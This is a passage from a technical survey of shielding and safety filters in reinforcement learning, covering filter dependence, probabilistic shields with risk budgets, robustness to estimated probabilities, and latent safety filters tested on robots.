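Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielding on five tasks. In the 9 × 9 grid with bombs, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order, and in a 15 × 9 grid it had to do this while avoiding another agent that circled the centre. The robots in both grids used Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions learned no faster than one with the ordinary penalty, and it never reached the reward the others did.

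On the larger grid, only the shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route. Robots that submitted one action at a time or were penalized for corrections settled on a worse route. Ranking may have helped by providing more data, since a corrected robot updated up to four actions in one step. Some of the faster learning on these grids could therefore come from the extra updates rather than from staying safe.

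The simulated car learned with a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the values of actions. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, where energy use had several local minima, all the learners found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. This held for both Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy method.

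In *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score. Besides enforcing the oxygen rule, it only stopped the agent from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The agent still had to learn, without the shield's help, how to find divers and avoid or destroy everything else.

### Hamilton and colleagues' 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues doubted results of this kind. When they tried to replicate published comparisons from the original code, they found three kinds of unfairness. Some researchers gave easier starting conditions only to the safe agents. Some made the ordinary agents continue after a crash, so those agents had to learn what to do in situations no real vehicle would recover from. Others tuned the settings of their own method but left the rival's at their defaults. Hamilton and colleagues report that almost all the claimed improvement disappeared after they corrected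 for these problems. They also objected to results from a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, because one run can look good by luck.

Their own study trained 880 agents, with ten seeds for each of 88 setups. It used an on-policy algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and an off-policy one, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Some agents trained without a filter, with or without a penalty for breaking the rules. The rest trained with a filter and stored either their own action, their own action with a penalty, or the corrected action. Each trained agent was then tested for 100 episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off.

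One task was to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. In the other, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from a second craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The researchers ran this docking task in two and three dimensions. Its main rule was a speed limit of about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres, which fell as the spacecraft came closer. The docking experiments used all four filters from the earlier comparison by Hobbs and colleagues, but the pendulum experiments used only one, a switching filter with a simulated backup policy.

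SAC agents that stored corrected actions balanced a pendulum for all 200 steps in every test, even with the filter off. PPO agents that stored corrected actions lasted 65 steps on average without the filter, while PPO agents that stored their own actions never failed. In two-dimensional docking with a precomputed switching filter, PPO agents that stored corrected actions never docked, and the filter had to intervene at almost every step.

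The next table shows how PPO agents that stored their own actions performed in two-dimensional docking. A violation is a step on which the agent broke a speed limit.

| Filter used in training | Penalty for corrections | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, precomputed set | no | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, precomputed set | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
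| Switching, simulated backup | no | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switching, simulated backup | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Barrier, precomputed set | no | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Barrier, precomputed set | yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Barrier, simulated backup | no | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Barrier, simulated backup | yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Most of these agents had come to depend on the filter, though the docking rate alone doesn't always show it. Agents from the first row docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke the speed limit on about two steps in three. A penalty removed the dependence under only one filter here. In three dimensions, it also worked under the simulated switching filter and nearly worked under the precomputed barrier. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, that a penalty makes this less likely, and that an agent's random seed partly determines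 the outcome.

They rate the precomputed switching filter best for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which they think lets the agent explore more and collect more varied data. Barrier filters steer the agent away from the boundary earlier, so agents succeeded sooner in training but earned lower returns. The simulated barrier filter failed in three dimensions. Agents trained in three dimensions without a filter, but with a penalty for violations, docked in 80 per cent of tests with this filter off and in 3 per cent with it on.

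This ranking of filters is less secure than the finding about dependence. For each of the four filters, the study also trained a new group of unfiltered agents with a penalty for violations. These groups should have differed only by chance, but in two dimensions their docking rates with the filter off ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. Some of the filters may also have let violations through. The penalty was 0.001 for an intervention and 1 for the worst ending, but under three of the four filters, unpenalised PPO agents averaged a total reward between −18 and −23 per episode with the filter on. Only the penalty for speeding, at least 0.1 per step, is large enough to explain such totals.

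Reward design mattered more than filtering. Across all the experiments, unfiltered agents with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend filtering with a penalty only if training itself has to be safe. For the pendulum, they added 5 to the reward at every step because most rewards would otherwise be negative, and an agent might learn to drop the pendulum quickly to end the episode. For docking, they chose rewards with PPO in mind, and SAC agents did badly. With penalties, the SAC agents quickly reached a steady return but almost never docked, and their episodes ran for nearly the full 1,000 steps.

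The study also found that filtering helped PPO more than SAC, but this is hard to interpret because SAC failed at docking. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, found the reverse on a pendulum. Their agents chose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one, with a 100-point penalty each time the filter overrode them. A deep Q-network learned to wait 0.4 seconds on average, while PPO waited only about 0.09 seconds and either acted as often as it could or kept triggering the filter. Haroon and colleagues suggest that large, rare penalties favour algorithms that can replay them from stored data. Hamilton and colleagues' penalty on the pendulum was only 1 point per correction, so the size of the penalty may determine which kind of algorithm does better, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

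### Training for a filter that stays

Hamilton and colleagues treat an agent's dependence on its filter as a fault, which it is if the filter will later be removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter stays. In that case, the agent should learn to work well with the filter, because a policy trained without it may repeatedly push against the limits and be pushed back, an oscillation they call chattering.

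In one study, researchers trained PPO to fly a simulated small quadrotor round a figure of eight, with a predictive safety filter. The permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so a perfect lap would have gone outside it. They tested three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising corrections by their size, and starting each episode only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. Combining all three gave the best results. With the filter on, these agents scored 214 out of a possible 250. Agents trained without the changes scored 200, or 210 if trained with the best penalty for violations. The share of training steps that broke a limit fell from at least 67 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution.

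Standard agents needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a score of 200 as filtered agents with safe starts. Using all three changes made each step take about five times as long to compute, so in a fast simulator the filtered agents would need about twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps matters when steps are slow or expensive, as on a real machine. In flights with a real quadrotor, the best filtered agent scored 20 per cent more than an agent trained with neither filter nor penalty, but only 1.5 per cent more than one trained with a penalty for violations.

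Hamilton and colleagues' criticisms apply to part of this comparison, because the standard agents could start training in states from which no policy could have recovered, and their episodes continued after violations. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested every agent from the same safe starting states, used five seeds and tried several penalties for both kinds of agent. The gain in final score over the best standard agent is only 2 per cent, well within the spread of the results.

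Zhang and colleagues use no penalty. Their task policy learns by PPO from the task reward alone and stores its own proposed actions, while a separate learned filter corrects them. In one test, a point can accelerate left or right and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward is highest 2 units away. A policy trained through the filter scored −220.6, close to the −219.4 of the best possible controller. When the researchers trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the score fell to −230.5 and only 97.5 per cent of runs stayed safe. In a driving task, the same change lowered the score from 19.2 to 9.0.

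The combination was tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. It kept the robot safe in 99.95 per cent of runs, and the robot earned 97 per cent of the return it earned without the filter. Zhang and colleagues note that their filter is only an approximation, so their result that filtering loses no reward does not strictly apply to it.

### When can the filter be removed?

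Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a post-shield must stay in place after training. If the agent earns the ordinary reward when the shield corrects an unsafe action, its final policy is likely to include unsafe actions. If it earns a penalty instead, it will probably avoid them, but this is not guaranteed. An agent trained with a pre-shield is no better prepared to act without one, because it has never tried the actions the shield withheld and has no reliable estimate of their value.

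The quadrotor experiments show how much the size of the penalty, α, matters. Without the filter, agents trained with α = 0.1 and α = 1 scored 11 and 31 respectively. Those trained with α = 10 scored 211 with or without the filter, about 3 points below the best filtered score. The α = 10 agents could therefore fly the course without the filter, but every group of agents broke the limits when it was off.

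Removing the filter after training is therefore reasonable only if it was there mainly to protect the equipment during training and an occasional violation afterwards is tolerable. The designer should penalise corrections and then test the agent with the filter off, counting violations as well as successes. These tests need many episodes because violations can be rare. The SAC agents that trained on the pendulum with a filter and no penalty averaged 199.8 steps out of 200 without it, an average that could result from a single early fall in 1,000 episodes. Even if an agent never fell in 1,000 episodes, the designer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the rule has to hold every time, the filter has to stay unless somebody can prove that the finished policy obeys the rule without it.

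## What can a shield guarantee when outcomes are random or its model is wrong?

The water tank's shield can prevent every overflow that its model allows, however unlikely, because the flows have hard limits. Many systems have no such limits. Suppose a robot is on a grid with lava, and every action, even waiting, has a one-in-a-million chance of moving it a square closer to the lava. The procedure that computes the winning region first removes the squares next to the lava, then the squares next to those, and continues until no squares are left. No shield can then guarantee that the robot never enters the lava. Yet a robot three squares away would have to drift three times in a row to reach it, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

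Probabilistic shields limit the probability of a violation, but they are much harder to build correctly than shields that forbid violations altogether.

### How permitted risks add up

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a practical version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Let R(s, a) be the risk of action a in state s, defined as in TempestPy, and let R_min(s) be the risk of the safest action. The shield compares the two and blocks an action that is too much riskier than the safest one. As a formula, it allows a only if

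δ · R(s, a) ≤ R_min(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest.

The numbers in this example come from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). A delivery robot has to cross three icy yards. In each of the first two, it can take a gritted path without risk or a shortcut over the ice, where it falls one time in ten. The third yard has only ice, with the same risk. The lowest possible risk for the whole trip is therefore 0.1. Taking one shortcut raises the risk to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and taking both raises it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the designer limits the risk to 0.2, the robot can take one shortcut but not both.

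In each of the first two yards, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19 and the gritted path a risk of 0.1, because the calculation assumes that the robot will be as careful as possible afterwards. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts, and the total risk exceeds the limit. Any δ above about 0.53 blocks both, so no value of δ allows exactly one. A fixed cap on the risk of each action, like the one in TempestPy, has the same weakness, since a cap of 0.2 would allow both shortcuts.

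Neither rule accounts for the risk the robot has already taken. To enforce the limit here, a shield must record whether the robot used the first shortcut, just as the shield for the bomb rule had to count steps.

The comparison with the safest action is also a problem when that action has no risk, because R_min(s) is then zero and the shield allows only risk-free actions, whatever the value of δ. A variant limits the difference between an action's risk and R_min(s) instead of their ratio, but it does not limit the total risk either.

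Many probabilistic shields also look only a fixed number of steps ahead, because calculating the risks for every state in advance takes too long in a large environment. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) calculate risks between decisions instead. While a factory robot travels down a corridor, their program works out the risk of each route it could take at the next junction. The program needs a model of how likely the other robots are to make each choice.

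A shield with too short a lookahead can miss most of the danger. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent choosing between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, while the other gave a higher reward but carried a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road every time. In another task, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, lengthening the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

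### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory is enough for the icy yards, but not for every environment. An absolute shield like the water tank's never lets the agent break the rule and never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed it anyway. Heck and colleagues call these properties safety and permissiveness. They prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both.

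Take a limit of 0.5. A coin toss sends a robot into either the left room or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a dangerous door, and the dangerous door leads to certain failure. The robot's risk depends on its plan for both rooms:

| Left room | Right room | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| safe door | safe door | 0 |
| dangerous door | safe door | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| safe door | dangerous door | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
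| dangerous door | dangerous door | 1 |

The first three plans are within the limit, so a fully permissive shield must allow them. The second plan uses the dangerous door in the left room and the third uses the one in the right room, so the shield must allow both doors. A robot with the fourth plan can then use the dangerous door in whichever room it enters, and it always fails. To prevent this, a shield has to block one of the doors, which interferes with a plan that was within the limit.

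No amount of memory helps, because the robot enters only one room in each run. The plans differ in what the robot would have done in the other room, and the shield never observes that.

The conflict also arises with much smaller risks. If each dangerous door led to failure 2 per cent of the time and the limit were 1 per cent, the robot could again use one dangerous door but not both. The conflict disappears with a limit of zero, because a plan is then acceptable only if it is safe in each room separately.

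### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield must make assumptions about the parts of the agent's plan that it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk of each choice on the current path, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and allows choices until the total exceeds the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk.

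In the icy yards, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, where 0.9 is the probability of getting that far. The total of 0.171 would exceed the allowance, so the shield sends the robot along the gritted path. In the two rooms, however, each dangerous door uses exactly the allowance of 0.5, and the shield allows both. The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable plan, but it does not guarantee that the limit holds.

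The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe, so it allows a risky action only after the agent has lowered the risk enough by acting safely. The riskiest trip across the yards has a risk of 0.271, and the robot must reduce this by at least 0.071 to meet the limit before it can take a shortcut. Taking the gritted path in the first yard reduces the risk by 0.081, and the shield then allows the shortcut in the second. It never allows the shortcut in the first yard, although using only that one would be equally safe. In the two rooms, it blocks both dangerous doors. This shield does guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, but it forbids many acceptable plans.

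What Heck and colleagues call saturated shields fall between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further plan would make it unsafe. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the dangerous door only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third lets the robot choose the dangerous door with a probability of up to one half in each room. None of the three is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to choose which plans to favour or leave the choice to chance.

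A program can build towards such a shield from a log of an agent's choices. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the logged choices one at a time. It adds a choice if the riskiest plan the shield would then allow is still within the risk limit. The order matters because a useless choice early in the log can use up so much of the limit that a better one later can't be added.

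The program can also do this while the agent is running, if it updates the shield only between episodes. Updating it mid-episode would bring back the problem of the two rooms. When the robot reached for the dangerous door on the left, the program would allow it because it had not allowed any other risk. In a run that led to the right-hand room, the program would allow the risk there for the same reason.

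### Giving the agent a risk budget

A different design avoids the conflict by making the agent declare its plan. In Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a budget y, which is the probability of violation it may still incur. When it chooses an action a, it must also assign a budget v(s′) to each state that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if

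Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where the sum is over all possible next states. Each v(s′) must be at least the lowest achievable risk from s′, so a failure state always costs 1.

Before the coin toss, the robot has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which uses the whole budget (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5) and lets it use the dangerous door on the left. It can also do the opposite, or assign 0.5 to each room. It cannot assign 1 to both, because that would require a budget of 1. In the icy yards, taking the first shortcut leaves a budget of at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11, for the second yard. The second shortcut requires 0.19, so the shield blocks it.

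The robot can carry out any of the three acceptable plans, and the limit still holds. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which covers shields that receive only the past and the agent's current choice of action. But the agent has to choose a budget for every possible outcome as well as an action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to make these choices in their experiments.

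### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, a power management problem with a battery, and two drone delivery tasks. The next table gives results for an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety, with a risk limit of 20 per cent. Each entry for a shield shows the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

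| Task | No shield | Absolute | Limit on added risk | Optimistic | Saturated, built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 100% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 16.5%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 24.2%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 58.6%, 97% | 20.0%, 74% |

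The absolute shield blocked 98 per cent of the agent's choices on the grid, although the agent would have met the 20 per cent limit without any shield. The pessimistic shield, which is not in the table, was about as restrictive. The shield that limited added risk often either behaved like the absolute shield or had no effect. On the large drone task, it kept the agent within the limit and allowed more choices than the saturated shield, but its design did not guarantee this result.

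The shields built from logs always stayed within the risk limit, as proved, and on both drone tasks they used all of the permitted risk. Shields built while the agent was running were usually only slightly stricter, but on the small drone task they allowed 54 per cent of choices, compared with 66 per cent for the shields built from logs.

These shields grant permission for one exact history at a time, so a log helps most when an agent repeats itself. An agent that acts at random rarely has the same history twice. On the small drone task, the saturated shield built from a random agent's log of a million steps allowed 72 per cent of its choices, no more than the absolute shield. A version that used only the current state allowed 81 per cent. With the reward-seeking agent on the same task, however, ignoring history reduced the share from 66 to 24 per cent.

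The computing costs were modest. Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of memory.

### When the probabilities are estimates

All these results assume that the designer knows the exact probabilities. If the robot in the icy yards falls 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the shield still allows one shortcut, but the risk of the trip is 1 − 0.85² = 0.28, well above the limit of 0.2. An absolute shield is less vulnerable to this error because its designer needs to know only which outcomes are possible, as the soundness condition for abstractions requires.

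A designer can estimate probabilities by counting outcomes, but small samples are misleading. If an action has succeeded in all 20 trials, the obvious estimate of its failure rate is zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a range called the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate after 20 successes could be as high as 17 per cent. If a model contains 1,000 unknown probabilities and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, each interval must be wider. The upper limit for this action then rises to 41 per cent. With the same requirement, it would be only 0.5 per cent after 2,000 successes in 2,000 trials.

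Their robust shield then requires, in the budget condition, that the expected cost of the next states be at most y even under the worst probabilities within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that the shield accepts stays within the limit during and after learning. The shield also accepts every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals, so it becomes less restrictive as data accumulate.

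The overall limit on the probability of a violation depends on both the risk limit and the confidence level. Suppose the risk limit is 1 per cent and the confidence is 95 per cent. There is up to a 5 per cent chance that some interval does not contain the true value, in which case nothing is guaranteed. Counting both possibilities, the probability of a violation could be almost 6 per cent. A designer who needs a very low risk therefore also needs very high confidence, which takes more data.

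Counting also cannot show that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore let the designer either supply the graph of the environment, which shows which states can follow which, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. In the second case, the program collects samples until it would almost certainly have seen any transition that exists. With a minimum of 1 per cent and the 1,000 unknown probabilities above, an action that always leads to the same state needs just over 1,050 trials.

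Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs, and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often broke the safety limit when samples were few, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit throughout. Their agents earned less with few samples but came close to the results for a fully known environment as samples increased. On the slippery version of *Pacman*, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small risk accurately, so the proof is better evidence of safety than these tests.

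### Learning the model while the agent is running

The robust shield needs samples before the agent starts, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has to collect its data in the real environment. Their program knows the graph but not the probabilities. It records what happens as the agent learns, then re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

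At the start, the shield has no data, and nearly every action appears to exceed the risk threshold. The shield then falls back on a second rule, which allows any action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available. When the intervals are so wide that all actions look equally bad, this rule allows them all, so the shield protects the agent least at the start, before data have been collected.

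A strictly enforced, cautious shield blocks actions that it has little data about, which prevents it from getting more data on them. It cannot distinguish an action that is known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5 per cent of steps when it explores. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

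In the gravity task, the final policy was unsafe in about 4 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.2 per cent for an agent without a shield and 4.5 per cent for one whose shield used the true probabilities. The method did less well when an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. In that task, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe, above the 5 per cent threshold. The agent had found a mediocre route early and had more data about it than about any other, so the shield rated that route as safer and kept the agent on it. Most of the experiments used estimates without a statistical guarantee. Intervals with a guarantee needed more data, and in some cases they never became narrow enough to be useful.

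Waga and colleagues assume still less, because their program doesn't need the graph. It infers an automaton from the sequences of actions and results it has observed. It arranges these sequences in a tree, then merges points that appear to behave alike. If an action led to a crash at one point, the shield also blocks it at every point merged with that one, so it can prevent some crashes that have no exact precedent. Merging on weak evidence would make the shield block many harmless actions, so the program merges two points only when their behaviour matches over a long stretch.

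The shield allows any action it has never observed, since the agent could not otherwise explore. It significantly reduced violations during training but cannot rule them out, because the program can recognise a crash only after at least one like it has occurred.

### Checking the model during operation

A model can also become wrong after testing, for instance when brakes wear or the wind rises. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, adds a continuous check to the reachability method. The filter computes its safe set from an approximate model and a range of possible disturbances estimated from data. It then compares the system's measured motion with that range. If they don't match, confidence in the safe set is lowered and the filter begins to intervene further from the set's boundary.

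Suppose the braking car's filter is designed for brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s², so a car travelling at 12 m/s needs at most 18 metres to stop. If the brakes have worn and deliver a tenth less, the car needs 20 metres. A filter that waits until the car is 18 metres from the wall will then brake too late, and the car will hit the wall at 3.8 m/s. But if the car has already braked gently a few times, the filter can detect the shortfall and start braking earlier.

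Fisac and colleagues tested their framework on a quadrotor that learned to control its own flight. Although the safety analysis used a very simple model of the vehicle, the quadrotor learned without crashing, and it moved away from a strong disturbance that the researchers introduced in mid-flight. The check can reveal only errors that affect the motion before the danger arrives, so gentle braking, for example, will not reveal that brakes fail under full pressure.

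### When the shield cannot observe the whole state

Even a perfect model is not enough if the sensors leave part of the state hidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) uses shields that track every state the agent might be in. After each action, the shield computes which states could follow and discards those that don't fit the new observation.

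In the water tank, the agent may open a closed valve only when the level is 93 litres or below. Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by up to 2 litres and reads 92, so the true level could be anywhere from 90 to 94. On this reading alone, the shield must keep the valve closed. But if the level was known to be between 90 and 92 a second ago, and the valve has been closed since, the level cannot have risen. It is therefore still 92 or below, and the agent may open the valve.

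The shield has to solve its game over these sets of states because checking each possible state separately is not enough. Suppose a robot might be in either of two corridors, one where it must soon turn left and another where it must soon turn right. It has a safe plan for each corridor, but if it can't find out which one it is in before it has to turn, no single plan is safe in both. The method needs only a list of which transitions and observations are possible, not their exact probabilities. Its main drawback is the size of the game, because n states can form 2ⁿ different sets.

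### Before there are any data

Every method that learns its model needs a default for untried actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat an untried action as dangerous until samples show otherwise, and with too few samples they cannot build a shield, whereas Waga and colleagues treat it as safe until something goes wrong.

Better statistics cannot remove the choice between risking an untried action and blocking it. Suppose two environments have behaved identically so far, but an untried action is harmless in one and destroys the agent in the other. A rule based only on the data must make the same decision in both. If it allows the action, it fails in the second environment, and if it blocks the action, the agent never learns that the action was harmless in the first. At the first step there are no data, so this applies to every action.

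Some knowledge must therefore come from outside the agent's experience, such as the graph of possible transitions, a bound on disturbances, a simulator or a tested backup policy. This knowledge doesn't have to be detailed. The water tank's shield needed only limits on the inflow and outflow to protect the tank from the first second.

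## How can an unsafe region be learned when nobody can write it down?

People can often recognise a failure without being able to define it. For example, a person can easily tell from a photograph that sweets have spilled out of a bag, but a margin function for spilling would have to describe the soft bag and the position of every sweet inside it, and a robot's camera cannot measure either. Designers can instead collect examples of failures and train a program to recognise them. The program must also find the rest of the unsafe set, which consists of states where no sweet has fallen yet but the robot can no longer prevent a spill.

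### Labels from people and from accidents

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent about four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari video games and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. A classifier then learned from the person's decisions and took over the blocking. The method prevented all the catastrophes that were simple to recognise but only reduced the number of more complex ones, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. An agent's behaviour keeps changing during training, so it keeps reaching situations unlike those the person labelled.

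The agent's own accidents can also supply the labels. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic state-action pair in a table, and their shield blocks any pair in the table. Several agents can share one table, so when one has an accident, the shield stops all of them from repeating it. In a small test environment, agents with this shield took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than agents without it. They also did better than agents using several other safe learning methods.

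The shield gives no protection before the first accident. After that, it helps only when the agent returns to exactly the same state, which almost never happens in an environment with continuous speeds and distances. A classifier trained on the table could generalise to similar states, but it might also block harmless actions or let a known mistake through. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using the table for known mistakes and the classifier for the rest.

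The learner must also identify which action caused a failure, since the mistake that makes a car hit a wall happens well before the impact. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent learns at once which action was catastrophic, and suggest that a simulator or accident investigators could supply this information. Reachability analysis instead needs labels only for the visible failures, and computes when each one became unavoidable.

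### Latent safety filters, step by step

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues applies reachability to camera images. Designers build and use it in four steps.

1. **Train a world model.** The robot records images and actions. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network predicts the next latent state from z and an action a. Training adjusts the networks so that these predictions agree with what the camera records next. Nobody has to decide what the numbers stand for.

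2. **Train a failure classifier.** Somebody labels the recorded images as acceptable or failed, and a small network learns a margin function ℓ(z) from the labels. Each acceptable image adds max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} to the training error, and each failed image adds max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}, where δ is a positive number. With δ = 0.5, an acceptable image that scores 0.2 adds 0.3, while one that scores 0.5 or more adds nothing. Training therefore pushes ℓ above zero for acceptable images and below zero for failures.

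3. **Compute the unsafe set in imagination.** A learning program solves the discounted safety equation given earlier for the steering car, using latent states in place of real ones and the world model in place of the laws of motion. It produces a value V(z) and a backup policy. Each imagined run starts from a real recorded image. In the car experiment it lasts only 25 steps, because longer runs drift away from anything in the training data.

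4. **Filter the actions.** The filter encodes the current image, predicts the next latent state under the task policy's action, and switches to the backup policy unless V of that state is above a threshold. In theory the threshold can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated task and 0.3 on a real robot to leave room for errors and delays.

The third step needs no further contact with the real world, so the program can try any action that might spill the sweets without spilling real ones.

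### Comparison with an exact solution

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on the steering car described earlier. They trained the world model on 2,000 runs of random steering, which included a picture of the scene and the car's heading at each step. The model's latent state had 544 numbers, while the car's true state has three variables.

In tests from 250 starting states where the exact solution guaranteed an escape, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240, and the network that learned from the true state did so in 246. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe, compared with 1.1 and 0.8 per cent for the other network. It was therefore slightly better at recognising danger but slightly worse at getting the car out of it. A filter has to do both, since recognising danger is of little use if the backup policy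 then steers into the obstacle.

In another test, the world model's training data included only driving straight and turning left. The resulting filter was too cautious because it classified a state as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. Missing data about failures would be more dangerous, because a filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues therefore state that the training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

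### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

In the second simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have forbidden harmless actions that the task required.

In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, the arm knocked over the red blocks. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks were down. The reachability value V had already become negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip and the arm could no longer keep them from falling.

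Nakamura and colleagues then ran a trained task policy from 50 starting positions. Training had penalised the policy for toppling blocks, but it still toppled them in 36 per cent of runs. With the latent safety filter, this fell to 20 per cent, and the share of runs in which the arm lifted the green block without toppling a red one rose from 64 to 80 per cent. No run ended with the task unfinished.

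They compared this with a filter that used the same world model and classifier but estimated the probability of a future failure. With a risk threshold of 0.1, blocks fell in 28 per cent of runs and 4 per cent were unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced falls only to 22 per cent and left 70 per cent of runs unfinished. The latent safety filter struck a better balance between preventing falls and finishing runs. However, its improvement over the unfiltered policy was eight runs out of 50, and it still let a block fall in one run out of five.

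### An open bag of sweets

The hardware experiment used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which a person used the arm to pick up the bag safely, and 150 in which sweets spilled. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the visible spills by hand.

They first put the filter between the arm and a person controlling it remotely. When the person grabbed the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement and the sweets stayed in. It slowed side-to-side movements of the bag, and it did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

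For a more controlled test, they deliberately trained a bad policy. Its human demonstrators sealed the bag's opening from the inside so that nothing could fall out, then lifted the bag by the closed end. The policy copied this movement, which spills an open bag. Without the filter, it spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85 per cent of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those runs lost a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24 per cent of the contents.

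A good policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. These samples are small. With 4 failures in 15 runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 8 to 55 per cent. The reduction in the amount spilled is at least as persuasive as the drop in how often the arm spilled anything.

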